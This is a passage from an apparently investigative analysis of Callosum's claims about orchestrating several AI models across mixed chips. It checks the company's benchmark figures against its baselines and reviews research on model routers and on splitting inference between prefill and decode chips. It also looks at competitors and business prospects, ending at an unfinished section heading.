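The helper cut the cost of using GPT-5.2 by a factor of 3.7, a substantial saving from orchestration, but it saved almost nothing with Kimi. Bertagnoli presented Kimi with the helper as 18 times cheaper than GPT-5.2 alone. That figure is correct, but nearly all of the saving came from replacing GPT-5.2 with Kimi. Kimi alone would cost a customer less than a quarter as much as GPT-5.2 with the helper.

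The helper may still be worth adding to Kimi for its speed. According to the written version of the talk, the mixtures did better overall than the single models on Callosum's chart when cost and time are considered together.

According to the text of Callosum's post, the small model does the zoom step 11 times faster than the large one, but the chart shows 6.7 times. This hardly changes the estimate for the whole job. With the chart's figure, the steps that moved must have taken 78% of the original time instead of 73%. The discrepancy suggests that nobody checked the numbers very carefully before publication.

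### Bolder claims with fewer details

In February, Callosum told Kahn that its system was twice as accurate, seven times faster and four times cheaper on complex work, such as automating the use of a computer, compared with running the same work on identical hardware. The company didn't name the task, the model or the chips.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so if the system doubled it, the baseline was right at most half the time. Either the work was very hard or the baseline was weak. Accuracy came nowhere near doubling in the VisualWebArena results. "Identical hardware" is also ambiguous because it covers the chips but not the models. A better model could account for the whole gain in accuracy.

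The August claims are more modest and slightly more specific. According to the announcement on AlbionVC's page, Callosum's platform ran complex agentic workloads in financial services four times faster, cut computing costs by 70% and improved the success rate by 10%. The baseline was a single frontier model (one of the most capable available) running on ordinary GPUs. The results came from Callosum's partnership with Cerebras, but Cerebras gave no performance figures in its own press release that day.

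A 10% improvement could be relative or in percentage points. If the single model completed 60% of the tasks, the mixed system completed 66% in the first case and 70% in the second. If the gain is relative, the cost of each successful task falls by 73%, to 0.3 ÷ 1.1 = 27% of what it was. Callosum's fee would reduce that saving, unless "computing costs" already include the fee.

SiliconANGLE reported another claim the same day, that Callosum completes "some inference tasks" 3.7 times faster than GPT-5.6 Luna and with better output. Luna is OpenAI's fast, cheap model, so it is a tougher comparison than GPT-5.2. But Callosum could have chosen its best cases, because the claim covers only "some" tasks, and it includes no cost figure.

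To reproduce any of these results, an outsider would need the tasks, the number of tasks, the exact models and settings, the chips, the prices at the time, and the rules for marking answers right or wrong. Some of these details are also missing for the OOLONG result. AI Engineer points out that Bertagnoli's talk doesn't specify which part of the benchmark he used, how he added up the times or how the systems compared in accuracy.

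It also matters whether the baseline reused its KV cache. The 30-call kettle job had 712,500 input tokens, of which only 45,500 were new. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for input that is already in its cache, according to Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna*. With a cache that works every time, the input bill is therefore equivalent to

45,500 + 667,000 ÷ 10 = 112,200 tokens,

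less than a sixth of the full amount. A careless baseline that paid full price for every token could make almost any rival look several times cheaper.

### Model, chip or orchestration?

Callosum's systems usually use a cheaper model for part of the work, run some of it on a faster chip and divide the job differently, all at the same time. A few published comparisons change only one of these and show roughly how much each can contribute.

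Switching to a cheaper model can explain the largest cost savings. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Kimi made the shopping tasks about 17 times cheaper without a helper. OpenAI offers a similar saving without a change of supplier. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports that Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task and nearly nine times the speed. That would beat both the cost and speed gains in Callosum's OOLONG headline, although OpenAI was describing its own product and not results on the OOLONG tasks.

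A faster chip can explain most of the speedup. Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its own hardware for GDP-Val, a benchmark of office work such as legal briefs and financial models, and finished the work 5.6 times faster with no loss of quality. The model was the same, so the chip and its software made the difference. Callosum's fastest OOLONG result was about five times faster and its August result four times faster. Both involved Cerebras, so the hardware could account for them without orchestration. Cerebras has a commercial interest in its own result because it sells the chips, and a faster chip isn't necessarily cheaper.

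Cerebras' other comparison involved different models as well as different chips. Sol on Cerebras chips took just over 11 hours to complete an exam of 2,500 difficult questions, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took more than three days. Because both the model and the chip differed, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the nearly sevenfold gap.

The best evidence for orchestration is the GPT-5.2 shopping test, where the cost fell by 73% even though the main model stayed the same. Part of the saving comes from the small model's low price, but someone had to work out which steps that model could safely do, and Callosum sells that service. The saving also depends on the main model being expensive. The Kimi result shows that orchestration saves very little when the main model is already cheap.

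For the same reason, customers can't multiply the separate gains to estimate the combined saving. Multiplying a 17-fold saving from Kimi by a 3.7-fold saving from the helper would give a 63-fold saving and a cost of just over a cent a task, but using both cost about 5 cents.

### The baselines have aged

Every model in these comparisons now has a cheaper or better successor. The table shows list prices per million tokens, taken from M-GATE for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and from Willison's list of 22 September 2026 for the models released since GPT-5.6.

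| Model | Role | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Possible OOLONG baseline | $1.25 | $10 |
| GPT-5.2 | Shopping baseline | $1.75 | $14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Coworker AI baseline | $5 | $25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Speed baseline in August | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Newer, cheap | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Newer, mid-priced | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Newer, expensive | $4 | $20 |
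| GPT-6 Astra | Newer, most expensive | $10 | $50 |

GPT-6 Luna costs 17.5 times less than GPT-5.2 for input and 28 times less for output. If it used the same number of tokens as GPT-5.2, a shopping task would cost 3 to 5 cents instead of 83, compared with 22 cents for Callosum's GPT-5.2 mixture and 5 cents for Kimi. The $3.20 OOLONG task would cost between $0.16 and $0.26, about the same as Callosum's cheapest version or less. However, models differ in how many tokens they use, and Luna might not succeed as often. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that it does better on benchmarks than GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI ranked with the previous year's best models.

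The Coworker AI comparison is less outdated. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5, and Anthropic says typical jobs cost about 40% less overall because the new model uses fewer tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). That is only slightly less than the 44% Callosum saved on long inputs, and customers can get it by changing the model name.

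Price changes can make a cost comparison outdated before it is published. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Cuts Prices on Select Models to Make High-Volume Work Economical* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% at the end of July. Three weeks later, Callosum announced that it was faster than Luna. By then, any cost comparison from before the cut would have overstated Luna's price fivefold. Willison noted that OpenAI also planned to raise its GPT-5.6 prices by 25% in November.

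Callosum's method could still work, because its software can use the new models too. The price gap between expensive and cheap models has also widened. GPT-5 cost 25 times as much per token as GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its family, whereas GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna. A customer who needs Astra for a few hard steps has a strong reason to use a cheaper model for the easy ones. But the old results can't show how much that customer would save, and a customer who can use Luna for every step has little left to save.

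### A test for a few thousand dollars

A fair test would run the same shopping tasks through several setups, with the cache switched on in all of them.

| Setup | Models | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Large | A large model does everything | GPUs |
| Cheap | A cheap model does everything | GPUs |
| Divided | Callosum divides the job, and the large model does every step | GPUs |
| Random | The cheap model does some of the steps, picked at random | GPUs |
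| Chosen | The cheap model does the same number of steps, picked by Callosum's software | GPUs |
| Full | As in "Chosen" | Callosum's choice |

The difference between "Large" and "Cheap" measures the effect of the cheaper model, and the difference between "Chosen" and "Full" measures the effect of the chips. If "Divided" beats "Large", dividing the job helps, for instance because ordinary code has replaced some calls. The software's predictions are worthless unless "Chosen" completes more tasks than "Random". The comparison between "Cheap" and "Full" matters most to a customer, since anyone can buy the cheap model directly.

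Both models would have to be open-weight so that the tester could move them from one chip to another. At GPT-5.2's price of $0.83 per task, running all 466 tasks would cost $387 per setup, or about $2,300 for all six. Open-weight models should cost less. Three complete runs, to see how much the results vary by chance, would cost less than $7,000. The faster chips would add some cost, and somebody would have to set up the websites.

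As of early December 2026, no customer or outside laboratory appears to have published such a test or any other measurement of Callosum's system. *Callosum Raises a $100 Million Seed Led by Atomico* stresses that the August figures come from the company and its lead investor, and that Bloomberg did not verify them. The conference profile for Bertagnoli's talk lists cybersecurity, finance and enterprise automation as areas where customers already use the software, but gives no results from any of them. In November, Callosum's home page promised "orders-of-magnitude improvements" in capabilities and cost, without accompanying test figures or prices.

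## Is a mix of models and chips better in general?

Researchers outside Callosum have tested two ideas behind its system: choosing among several models, and running one model across different chips. Both can save money, but not always, and a simple rule or one strong model sometimes does just as well. The founders argue more broadly that any group of parts working together does best when the parts differ.

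### The founders' theory

*The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (Artis, Akarca and Achterberg, 2026) applies this claim to ecosystems, brains, economies and computers. Guillhem Artis is a colleague of the founders at Callosum. The three first shared the manuscript on 26 February 2026, the day the company announced its $10.25 million round. This section discusses the April version.

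Their theory describes a group of agents that divide up work, where an agent can be a species, a nerve cell, a worker, a model or a chip. Each agent has a skill curve, which is a bell curve drawn around a circle where every point stands for one kind of task. The peak marks the agent's specialism, and the width shows how far its skills spread. The area under every curve is one, so an agent that gets better at some tasks must get worse at others.

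A network links the agents, and a matrix called Q records the strength of each link. The group's joint output is

W = 1ᵀ(I + Q)w.

Here w lists what each agent produces alone. The identity matrix I keeps that output, Q adds a share of what the agent's partners produce, and 1ᵀ sums the results. For two agents with a link of strength q, the formula becomes W = (1 + q)(w₁ + w₂). The link raises output by the same factor whether the agents are alike or different, so a mixed group can do better only if its skills fit the work better.

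Another curve on the same circle shows the demand for each task. An optimisation program repeatedly shifts the peaks and widths of the agents' curves to reduce any shortfall, but it does not penalise overproduction. In most of the simulations, the agents end up with different skills.

The paper derives its Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity from this. Under the principle, a system that optimises its performance becomes more mixed, up to a limit set by the variety of its work. The network determines how far the differences spread. The principle applies at every layer, so varied work calls for varied models, which in turn call for varied chips.

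### Three skills, two agents

An example with three skills shows why specialists can do better. Suppose a job needs one unit of the first skill, none of the second and one of the third, written (1, 0, 1). Two agents without a link each have one unit of skill.

| Pair | Skills of each agent | Joint output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different specialists | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | Meets the demand |
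| Two copies of one specialist | (1, 0, 0) twice | (2, 0, 0) | Lacks the third skill |
| Two generalists | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) twice | (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) | A third short on both skills |

The generalists fail because a third of their ability is in a skill the job doesn't need. But a link of strength 0.5 would raise their output to (1, 1, 1), which is enough. Artis and colleagues also found in their simulations that a uniform group was sufficient when resources were plentiful.

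Another pair of identical agents, each with the skills (1/2, 0, 1/2), would succeed even without a link, because together they would produce exactly (1, 0, 1). To keep the analysis simple, the theory gives each agent's skills the shape of a bell curve, which has only one peak, so it leaves out such agents. Language models often have several unrelated strengths, such as programming and translation, so two copies of one model may handle a wider range of tasks than the theory allows.

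### What would a bigger generalist cost?

A larger generalist with one unit of every skill, (1, 1, 1), could do the job alone, but the theory excludes it by assuming that every agent has the same total skill. Yet large language models are usually better than small ones at most things. The paper lists among its limitations that the theory doesn't handle agents that differ substantially in overall skill.

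In practice, the choice depends on the generalist's price. If two specialists cost 10 cents each per job and the software that assigns the work adds 2 cents, the generalist is the better buy below 22 cents. The theory can't be used for this comparison because it measures efficiency per agent, as if all agents cost the same.

The advantage of a mix also shrinks as a system grows. In one simulation with 2 to 25 agents, mixed hardware came close to its best performance with four agents. Identical hardware needed about 11 to catch up, and after that the two did equally well. The setup favoured the mix, because its chips had exactly the two specialisms the work required, while the identical chips were specialised in something midway between them that was rarely needed. According to the paper, the sizes are arbitrary, so the result doesn't show that four specialised chips can replace 11 GPUs.

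A mix also has to suit the work. In another simulation, performance on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.69 with identical hardware and 0.94 with hardware matched exactly to the work. Shifting each chip's specialism by about 3% of the circle lowered the score to 0.81, cancelling about half the gain. When the work started at the uniform group's specialism and drifted at random, the uniform group produced four times as much on average as the mixed group, though the mixed group's output varied 41% less.

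The theory also assumes that every task goes to the agent best suited to it, which is the service Callosum sells. The authors argue that a mix would still be better if the tasks were assigned at random, just as an investor is safer with a range of shares. The three-skill case doesn't support this. If the job's two tasks are assigned at random, one to each agent, the two different specialists finish both tasks half the time and neither the other half, whereas two copies of the first specialist always finish exactly one. Both pairs average one task, so the mix has no advantage unless the tasks are assigned well.

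### Choosing among language models

A router is a program that picks a model for each request. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routers using 33 models and 21 sets of test questions. Its cost comparison used 13 leading models and ten sets, covering areas such as maths, programming and tool use. GPT-5 was the best single model. The best routers either beat its average accuracy by up to 4% or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. That saving is less than half the 70% Callosum announced in August, although the company was describing longer jobs with many steps.

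Several routers did not match GPT-5 at any setting. The commercial router OpenRouter scored 24.7% lower, even though GPT-5 was one of the models it could choose.

The results for individual models show what a customer can do without a router. Running all ten sets cost $416 with GPT-5, which averaged 66%, and $22 with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model that averaged 55%. A customer who could accept the lower accuracy would save about 95% by using Qwen for everything. But on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, GPT-5 solved only 15.8% of the problems, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 34.6%. A customer could have got that improvement with a single rule that sends all software faults to Claude.

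Such rules are hard to beat. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores from the other part of the benchmark, which used 20 small models of similar size.

| Way of choosing | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random model for each question | 48.8 |
| The best single model for everything | 68.0 |
| The best router | 71.9 |
| The best model for each set of questions | 73.1 |
| A correct model for each question, if one exists | 91.6 |

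No router beat the rule of using one model per set of questions, although that rule had the unfair advantage of using the test results to pick the models. The best router, Avengers, similarly sorted questions into groups and used the model that had done best on each group.

The last row makes better routing look easier than it is, because some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. If 20 models guess at random on a question with four options, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one is right, and a perfect chooser would pick that model's answer.

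In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), Lu, Zhang and colleagues checked how much luck matters. On their own benchmark of nine models, a perfect chooser scored 82.7%. When they asked each model ten times and counted only the majority result, the score fell to 81.7%, so luck explained little of the gap on that benchmark.

They also compared 21 routers on five benchmarks and found that the best five were only 0.22 points apart on average. One simple method, which looks up similar past questions and picks the model that handled them best, averaged 76.95%, against 77.01% for the top router. The best setup was at least 10.6 points below a perfect chooser on every benchmark, and 29.4 points below on one.

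The routers had mostly learned which models are good in general, and they did badly on questions that only a few models could answer. In the nine-model benchmark, the questions that at most three models got right made up 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the gap. A training set of about 300,000 questions, larger language encoders and further tuning together improved eight routers by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest that a router may need part of a model's answer to predict whether the model will succeed.

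This is a warning for Callosum, whose software, according to Bertagnoli, predicts which model suits a task. But these benchmarks test the choice of one model for a whole question or task, while Callosum first divides a job into steps, which can differ more than two exam questions do. A step that only zooms in on a screenshot, for example, is easy to recognise. Larger savings are therefore possible on such jobs, but these studies provide no direct evidence of them.

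### Running one model on two kinds of chip

Prefill and decode put different demands on a chip, so most experiments with mixed hardware use a different kind of chip for each phase. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such a system on real hardware. Four chips from the American company Tenstorrent handled prefill, and one Nvidia A100, an older GPU with faster and more expensive memory, handled decode. The paper compares this system with two A100s, one for each phase, by measuring how many requests per second each system could serve while meeting its time limits for at least 90% of them.

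| Size of the Qwen3 model | Requests served, relative to two A100s | Requests served per dollar of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.5 times | 0.8 times |
| 8 billion | 2.3 times | 3.5 times |
| 14 billion | 3.2 times | 4.8 times |
| 32 billion | 1.9 times | 3.0 times |

The identical GPUs performed better with the smallest model because a single A100 processed its short inputs faster than the four Tenstorrent chips did. With the larger models, the A100 doing prefill became the bottleneck.

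The gains per dollar depend heavily on the prices assumed. Wei and colleagues priced a Tenstorrent chip at a twelfth of an A100, and they left out electricity and engineers' time. Splitting the phases between the two kinds of chip also didn't always help much. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the mixed system served only 1.1 times as many requests as the same five chips did when each kind handled whole requests, so most of the benefit there came from adding cheap chips.

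The researchers also switched off the reuse of cached text, which the Tenstorrent software didn't support. That makes their result a poor guide to agentic workloads, where the cache can supply more than 90% of the input, leaving much less prefill for cheap chips to do.

*PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on recorded agentic requests with the cache switched on. Nvidia H100s handled prefill, and H200s, which have faster memory, handled decode in another data centre. At best, the system delivered 37.5% more output for its cost than identical chips in a single data centre. This gain is much smaller than those with Tenstorrent's chips, but the workload is closer to what Callosum's customers do.

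The same researchers, most of them at the company Infinigence-AI, compared systems built from five other makers' chips with a system of eight H100s. Only one of the five beat the H100s in either phase, running at 210% of their speed in decode but 81% in prefill. The slowest ran at 3.5% in decode and 25% in prefill. The paper doesn't name the makers or give prices, so some of the slower chips might still be worth buying, but many ways of mixing hardware are clearly bad.

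Simulations of future hardware give less reason to mix chips. *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) used a computer model, calibrated with published measurements, to compare designs under the same power limit. All of them separated prefill from decode. Some also divided decode, so that one group of chips read the KV cache and another read most of the model's parameters. Using a different kind of chip for each group made little difference. In eight cases, Hadidi moved the parameter-reading work to GPUs, which did it faster each time, but decode as a whole produced fewer tokens per kilowatt.

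These results are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues. Hadidi compared output per kilowatt, while Tenstorrent's chips did better largely because they cost less to buy, so an operator short of electricity might choose differently from one short of money.

Hadidi's work also shows how much the measured benefit of a design depends on the baseline. Another team had measured 1.35 to 1.45 times as much decode output per GPU after dividing decode between two groups. In Hadidi's model, which could rearrange both designs within the same number of GPUs, the divided design produced only 0.94 times as much as the undivided one.

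*Demystifying the Design Space and Best Practices for Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some companies already run commercial systems with different chips for prefill and decode. Several of the paper's authors work for the chipmaker MetaX, which has a commercial interest in mixed hardware. The paper also says that operators sometimes choose their prefill chips based on what they can get, so part of this use reflects shortages.

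Nvidia is also moving towards mixed hardware. Its Vera Rubin platform combines its own GPUs with Groq chips, which have much faster memory. Nvidia announced a Vera Rubin system 18 days after Artis and colleagues shared their manuscript, and they describe this as validation of their prediction. The announcement is good evidence that Nvidia expects to sell mixed hardware, but one product can't confirm a rule about all systems.

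### The price of mixing

Moving a 10-gigabyte KV cache from one chip to another takes 0.1 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second. But network speeds are usually measured in gigabits per second, and a byte has eight bits. The 100-gigabit link that Wei and colleagues used carried about 10 gigabytes a second in practice, so moving the same cache would take about a second. Over a 20-gigabit line between data centres, it would take at least four seconds.

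Agentic workloads can multiply this delay. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needs about 2 gigabytes of cache for 8,000 tokens. The kettle job makes 30 calls, with 712,500 input tokens in all. If the prefill chip sent the whole cache again for each call, it would send 178 gigabytes, which takes about 18 seconds at 10 gigabytes a second. If the decode chip kept what it had already received, the prefill chip would only have to send the cache for 45,500 tokens, which is about 11 gigabytes and takes about 1.1 seconds.

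Engineers can hide much of the remaining delay. A model consists of layers that run one after another, so the prefill chip can send the cache for the early layers while it works on the later ones. Wang and colleagues found that a typical transfer between the H100s and the H200s took a quarter of a second, but the slowest 1% took about 19 seconds or more. They put a few extra decode chips next to the prefill chips to start generating the answer while the cache was in transit.

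Specialised chips can also sit idle. *Cronus*, a 2025 paper on mixed GPUs, describes how, in a fixed pair, a fast GPU doing prefill periodically has to wait for a slow one doing decode. A change in demand can leave chips idle in a large system too. Suppose ten chips handle prefill, ten others handle decode, and each can process one request a second. If customers start asking for answers twice as long, the decode chips manage only five requests a second and half the prefill chips have nothing to do. If all 20 chips were identical, the operator could move three from prefill to decode and serve 6.5 requests a second, 30% more.

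Each kind of chip needs its own software too. Tenstorrent's chips store the cache in a different number format and layout from the A100's. Wei and colleagues had to modify Tenstorrent's software, write faster code for copying the cache off its chips, and write another program to convert the cache on the A100. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) proposes a general module for converting the cache between different makers' chips, but Wei and colleagues point out that it was evaluated only in simulation.

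This work pays off only on a large scale. If it takes two engineers at $300,000 a year each, and the mix cuts the hardware bill by a third, the operator breaks even when the original bill is $1.8 million a year. A company such as Callosum could spread the cost over many customers.

Different chips also round numbers differently. A tiny change in the scores can change which of two nearly equal tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Wei and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 97.4% on a set of maths problems with or without the mix, while its score rose by 1.4 points on one harder exam and fell by 1.4 points on another. However, these two exams are too noisy to rule out a small loss. On one of them, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 67.8% to 75.3% when both phases used the less precise format. That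 rise is probably noise, since lower precision is unlikely to make a model better at maths.

Mixing models carries a larger risk, because one model's mistake becomes another's input. The founders' theory doesn't capture this risk because it treats a job as a collection of separate tasks. The authors acknowledge that real work often has to happen in a particular order.

Suppose a strong model charges 10 cents for each of ten steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. It completes 0.99¹⁰ = 90% of jobs correctly, at $1 each. Now let a small model that is right 95% of the time do four of the steps almost for free. The cost falls to about $0.60, but only

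0.99⁶ × 0.95⁴ = 77%

of jobs come out right. The mix is still cheaper if a failed job costs little to fix. Above about $2.90 per failure, the strong model is the better choice.

### One strong model on identical chips

An operator who runs one strong model on one kind of chip avoids most of these costs. Customers can also switch to a new model without working out again which steps it should do. Cheap general models are improving quickly, so a company that spends months dividing up a job may find that the next one can do all of it.

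Chips last longer than models, which is another reason to avoid specialised chips. Hadidi estimates that operators who commit to hardware early lose a median of 36% of their potential output as models and conditions change. Redistributing the work across the same chips cut the loss to 9%. This supports buying flexible chips, but it also supports using good allocation software, which is part of what Callosum offers.

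In reply, Callosum can point to the price gap between models. If only a few steps are hard, using cheap models for the easy ones can save more than the extra checks cost. Large operators can also keep several kinds of chip busy, because changes in one customer's demand matter less when thousands of customers share the system.

Systems that look uniform can also contain specialised parts. Many layers of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, each have 256 specialised blocks called experts, and each token uses only eight of them. GPT-5 has a built-in router. Developers can therefore get some of the benefits of specialisation inside a single product, even on identical chips. The founders could be right that specialists work better together, but that wouldn't mean customers should combine different models themselves.

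A customer has the best reason to use a mix of models and chips when a job has many easy steps that software can recognise and mistakes are easy to catch. Processing thousands of similar invoices is a good example, if the totals can be checked against the payments. Buying a kettle from an unfamiliar website is less suitable, because a misread price may go unnoticed until the customer has paid.

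## Can Callosum turn the savings into a business?

Callosum can charge a customer no more for a job than its software saves over the customer's next-cheapest option. That option keeps getting cheaper, and many other companies now offer parts of what Callosum sells. Callosum has some advantages, mainly its experience with unusual chips, but it has published too little about its customers and prices to show that it can make money from those advantages.

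### Who might buy it

The announcement on AlbionVC's page lists three groups of customers. Companies would buy answers from Callosum at a price or speed they can't get elsewhere. Cloud providers would use its software to run collections of different models and chips. National computing programmes would use it to avoid depending on a single supplier.

Most of the evidence concerns the first group. According to AI Engineer, Callosum reports that it cut the average time Round Treasury needs to extract data from a document from 15.9 seconds to 2.1. That is 7.6 times faster, but the figures don't show whether the work costs less. A thousand receipts would take 35 minutes instead of nearly four and a half hours, which matters if an accountant is waiting but hardly at all if the job runs overnight. AI Engineer calls this a "partner" case study, so Round Treasury may be paying less than the normal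 price, or nothing.

The other named user, Coworker AI, also sells its own model routing, which makes it a possible competitor as well as a customer. Calder writes in *Changing the equation on enterprise AI spend*, on the company's website, that its routing and its OM2 system together cut token costs 51-fold on a benchmark of 100 tasks. In Callosum's test on Coworker AI's reports, the saving was only about twofold. The two figures come from different tasks and baselines, and part of the 51-fold saving comes from giving the model better-chosen context.

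DCVC adds that fast-growing software platforms with heavy token use have deployed Callosum, but it doesn't name any. As an investor, DCVC benefits if the company appears to be in demand.

Callosum hasn't named a cloud provider as a customer. DCVC points out that the British government named Callosum in its AI hardware plan, which Blackman (2026), in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, puts at £1.1 billion, but being named in the plan isn't an order. Daws (2026), in *UK backs three AI chip firms with major contracts*, reports that on 7 December the government agreed to buy hardware from the chip companies Fractile, OLIX and Lumai before they sell it more widely. Callosum isn't one of the three, but a public data centre with several new kinds of chip would need software to share work among them, and supplying that software could be Callosum's best chance of a government contract.

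### How it might charge

Neither the launch announcement nor Callosum's home page gives a price. Its competitors charge in several ways:

- **By the token.** Doubleword, a British company that also received computing time from the Sovereign AI Fund, publishes a price list for each model. Customers get up to 50% off if they can wait a while for their answers, and up to 80% off if they can wait about a day.
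- **By the minute.** The American start-up Modular charges for the time a customer uses its hardware.
- **By the workload.** Decart's *Pricing* offers reserved capacity at more than 1,000 tokens a second, for a price that depends on the customer's traffic. Its slower service has public rates per token.

Callosum could also charge customers a share of what it saves them. That would suit its sales pitch, but it and the customer would have to agree on what the job would have cost without Callosum, and agree again each time a model's price changed.

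Doubleword's discounts compete with the 70% saving that Callosum advertises. A customer with many invoices to process and no deadline might save more by waiting until the next day for the results than by dividing the work among several models.

### What the partners contribute

Callosum's partnerships range from chips that customers can already use to laboratory research.

| Partner | What it contributes | Stage |
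|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium and Inferentia chips, rented through its cloud | In use, according to DCVC |
| Cerebras | Very fast chips for decode | Behind the August test results; access through Callosum's interfaces announced |
| Rebellions (South Korea) | Inference chips and racks | Target of more than 100 racks in the UK |
| Axelera (Netherlands) and Tendrils (UK) | Chip technology | Partnerships announced without details |
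| Supermicro (US) | Servers and other infrastructure | Partnership announced without details |
| Oriole Networks (UK) | Links that move data as light | Research in ARIA's lab |
| Lumai (UK) | Processors that calculate with light | Research in ARIA's lab; the government has agreed to buy early hardware |

Cerebras is the most important of these today. In an August press release, it said its capacity "will be available through Callosum APIs", so general access had not yet begun, though Callosum was already reporting results from financial services customers. In return, Cerebras hopes to reach more customers in Europe, where it is adding 200 megawatts of data centre capacity.

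The Rebellions deal could be much larger than anything Callosum has done so far. *Rebellions targets 100-plus NPU racks as UK steps up chip spending* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Korean company aims to deploy more than 100 racks in Britain through Callosum. The deployment has not yet happened, and it isn't clear who would pay for the racks. Rebellions has a firmer arrangement in Japan, according to Telecompaper's *ai& to deploy 100 Rebellions RebelRack units at Tokyo data centre*. The technology company ai& will make an initial purchase and then expand to as many as 100 racks, for an inference service that also mixes chips. So Rebellions can reach customers for mixed systems through companies other than Callosum.

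The research agency ARIA runs the Scaling Inference Lab, which The Next Web describes as a testbed for new computing technologies. Callosum is a founding member, and its job is to fit technologies such as Oriole's and Lumai's into large AI systems. The work may bring in little revenue for some time, but it gives Callosum early experience with hardware that few other software companies have used.

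### Nvidia and the clouds

DCVC argues that the big AI and cloud companies are bad at spreading work across different chips and models because they want to sell their own. The argument was more convincing in August than it is now.

On 1 December, Nvidia and Cerebras announced that they would work together for several years, using Nvidia's GPUs for prefill and Cerebras' chips for decode. Nvidia's open-source program Dynamo decides where and when to send each request. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) reports that Cerebras expects to offer the combination in its own cloud this year and that installation has begun in the first customers' data centres. The two companies gave no speeds, prices or customers' names, so nobody can yet say how well the combination works.

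Callosum's most important chip partner is therefore also working with Nvidia, whose dominance Callosum wants to weaken. Nvidia can afford to give Dynamo away because it earns its money from chips, whereas Callosum has to charge for its software. But the tasks the companies list for Dynamo don't include splitting a customer's job into steps or judging whether a small model can handle one of them. Callosum can still sell software that does this, and that software could even run on top of Dynamo.

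In a similar move, Amazon plans to connect its Trainium chips to Cerebras systems inside Bedrock, the service through which its cloud customers buy access to models. Companies that already use Bedrock could then get mixed hardware without signing a contract with a new supplier. Cirrascale, a smaller cloud provider, offers something even closer to what Callosum is pitching. It says it sends every request to the right model and the best available accelerator, without customers having to change their code.

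These deals still leave room for a neutral company. Amazon and Nvidia each include their own chips in their combinations, so neither has much reason to tell a customer that a Rebellions chip would do the job for less.

### Marketplaces and start-ups

Marketplaces offer many laboratories' models through one account. The cloud company DigitalOcean sells them at the laboratories' own rates, according to its *Inference Pricing*, and has built "inference routers" into the service. This makes it hard to charge much for simple routing. Callosum would have to choose models noticeably better than the built-in routers do, but in published comparisons the best routers performed almost equally well.

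Fireworks AI and Together AI, two larger platforms, specialise in open-weight models. Fireworks AI's *Own your specialized intelligence* advertises "the right model for every task" and displays the logos of Samsung, Uber, Notion, DoorDash and many others. The logos don't show how much each customer spends, but Fireworks evidently has far more companies to learn from than Callosum has named. Together AI's *Polymorphic Inference* describes software that keeps adjusting to new models, traffic and chips, with AI agents doing some of the tuning. If agents can learn to tune an unfamiliar chip, Callosum's expertise will be easier to copy.

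Modular is the start-up most like Callosum among those that run work on several makers' chips. It lists Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Qualcomm and Apple hardware as supported. Qualcomm has completed its acquisition of Modular, so AMD and Nvidia may now hesitate to share their plans with the company, which would help Callosum. A chip company might likewise pay well to acquire Callosum for its engineers, which would end Callosum's neutrality.

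### Customers and laboratories that do it themselves

A large customer can cut its AI costs on its own, as the business software company Salesforce did. Its assistant, Agentforce, once sent everything to a single rented model, and the bill rose in line with traffic. Salesforce's *How We Cut Inference Spend by Right-Sizing Our Models* describes how engineers studied records of past jobs, found the same few steps in almost all of them, and tuned an open-weight model for each step.

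One of these models routes each request to the part of the system that should handle it. Salesforce built it from an OpenAI open-weight model with 20 billion parameters. It takes about 26 milliseconds, compared with 1,446 for a leading general model, and Salesforce says it goes off topic half as often. Other models screen for attacks, rank search results and check answers, while a large model still does the difficult reasoning.

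This is much the same design as Callosum's, and Salesforce had the records of its own customers' jobs, an advantage no outside supplier could match. But the work took about 18 months, and the company doesn't say how much money it saved. A smaller business with fewer records might prefer to pay someone else to do it.

AI laboratories can also do the matching themselves. OpenAI announced a partnership with Cerebras in January 2026 and four weeks later released a smaller version of its GPT-5.3-Codex programming model that runs on Cerebras chips, as Willison noted. OpenAI chose both the model and the chip, so its customers only had to select a faster option from a menu. Laboratories also now sell the same model at several speeds and prices. But they won't send a customer to a competitor's cheaper model, so Callosum still has something to offer.

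### A customer with a million-dollar bill

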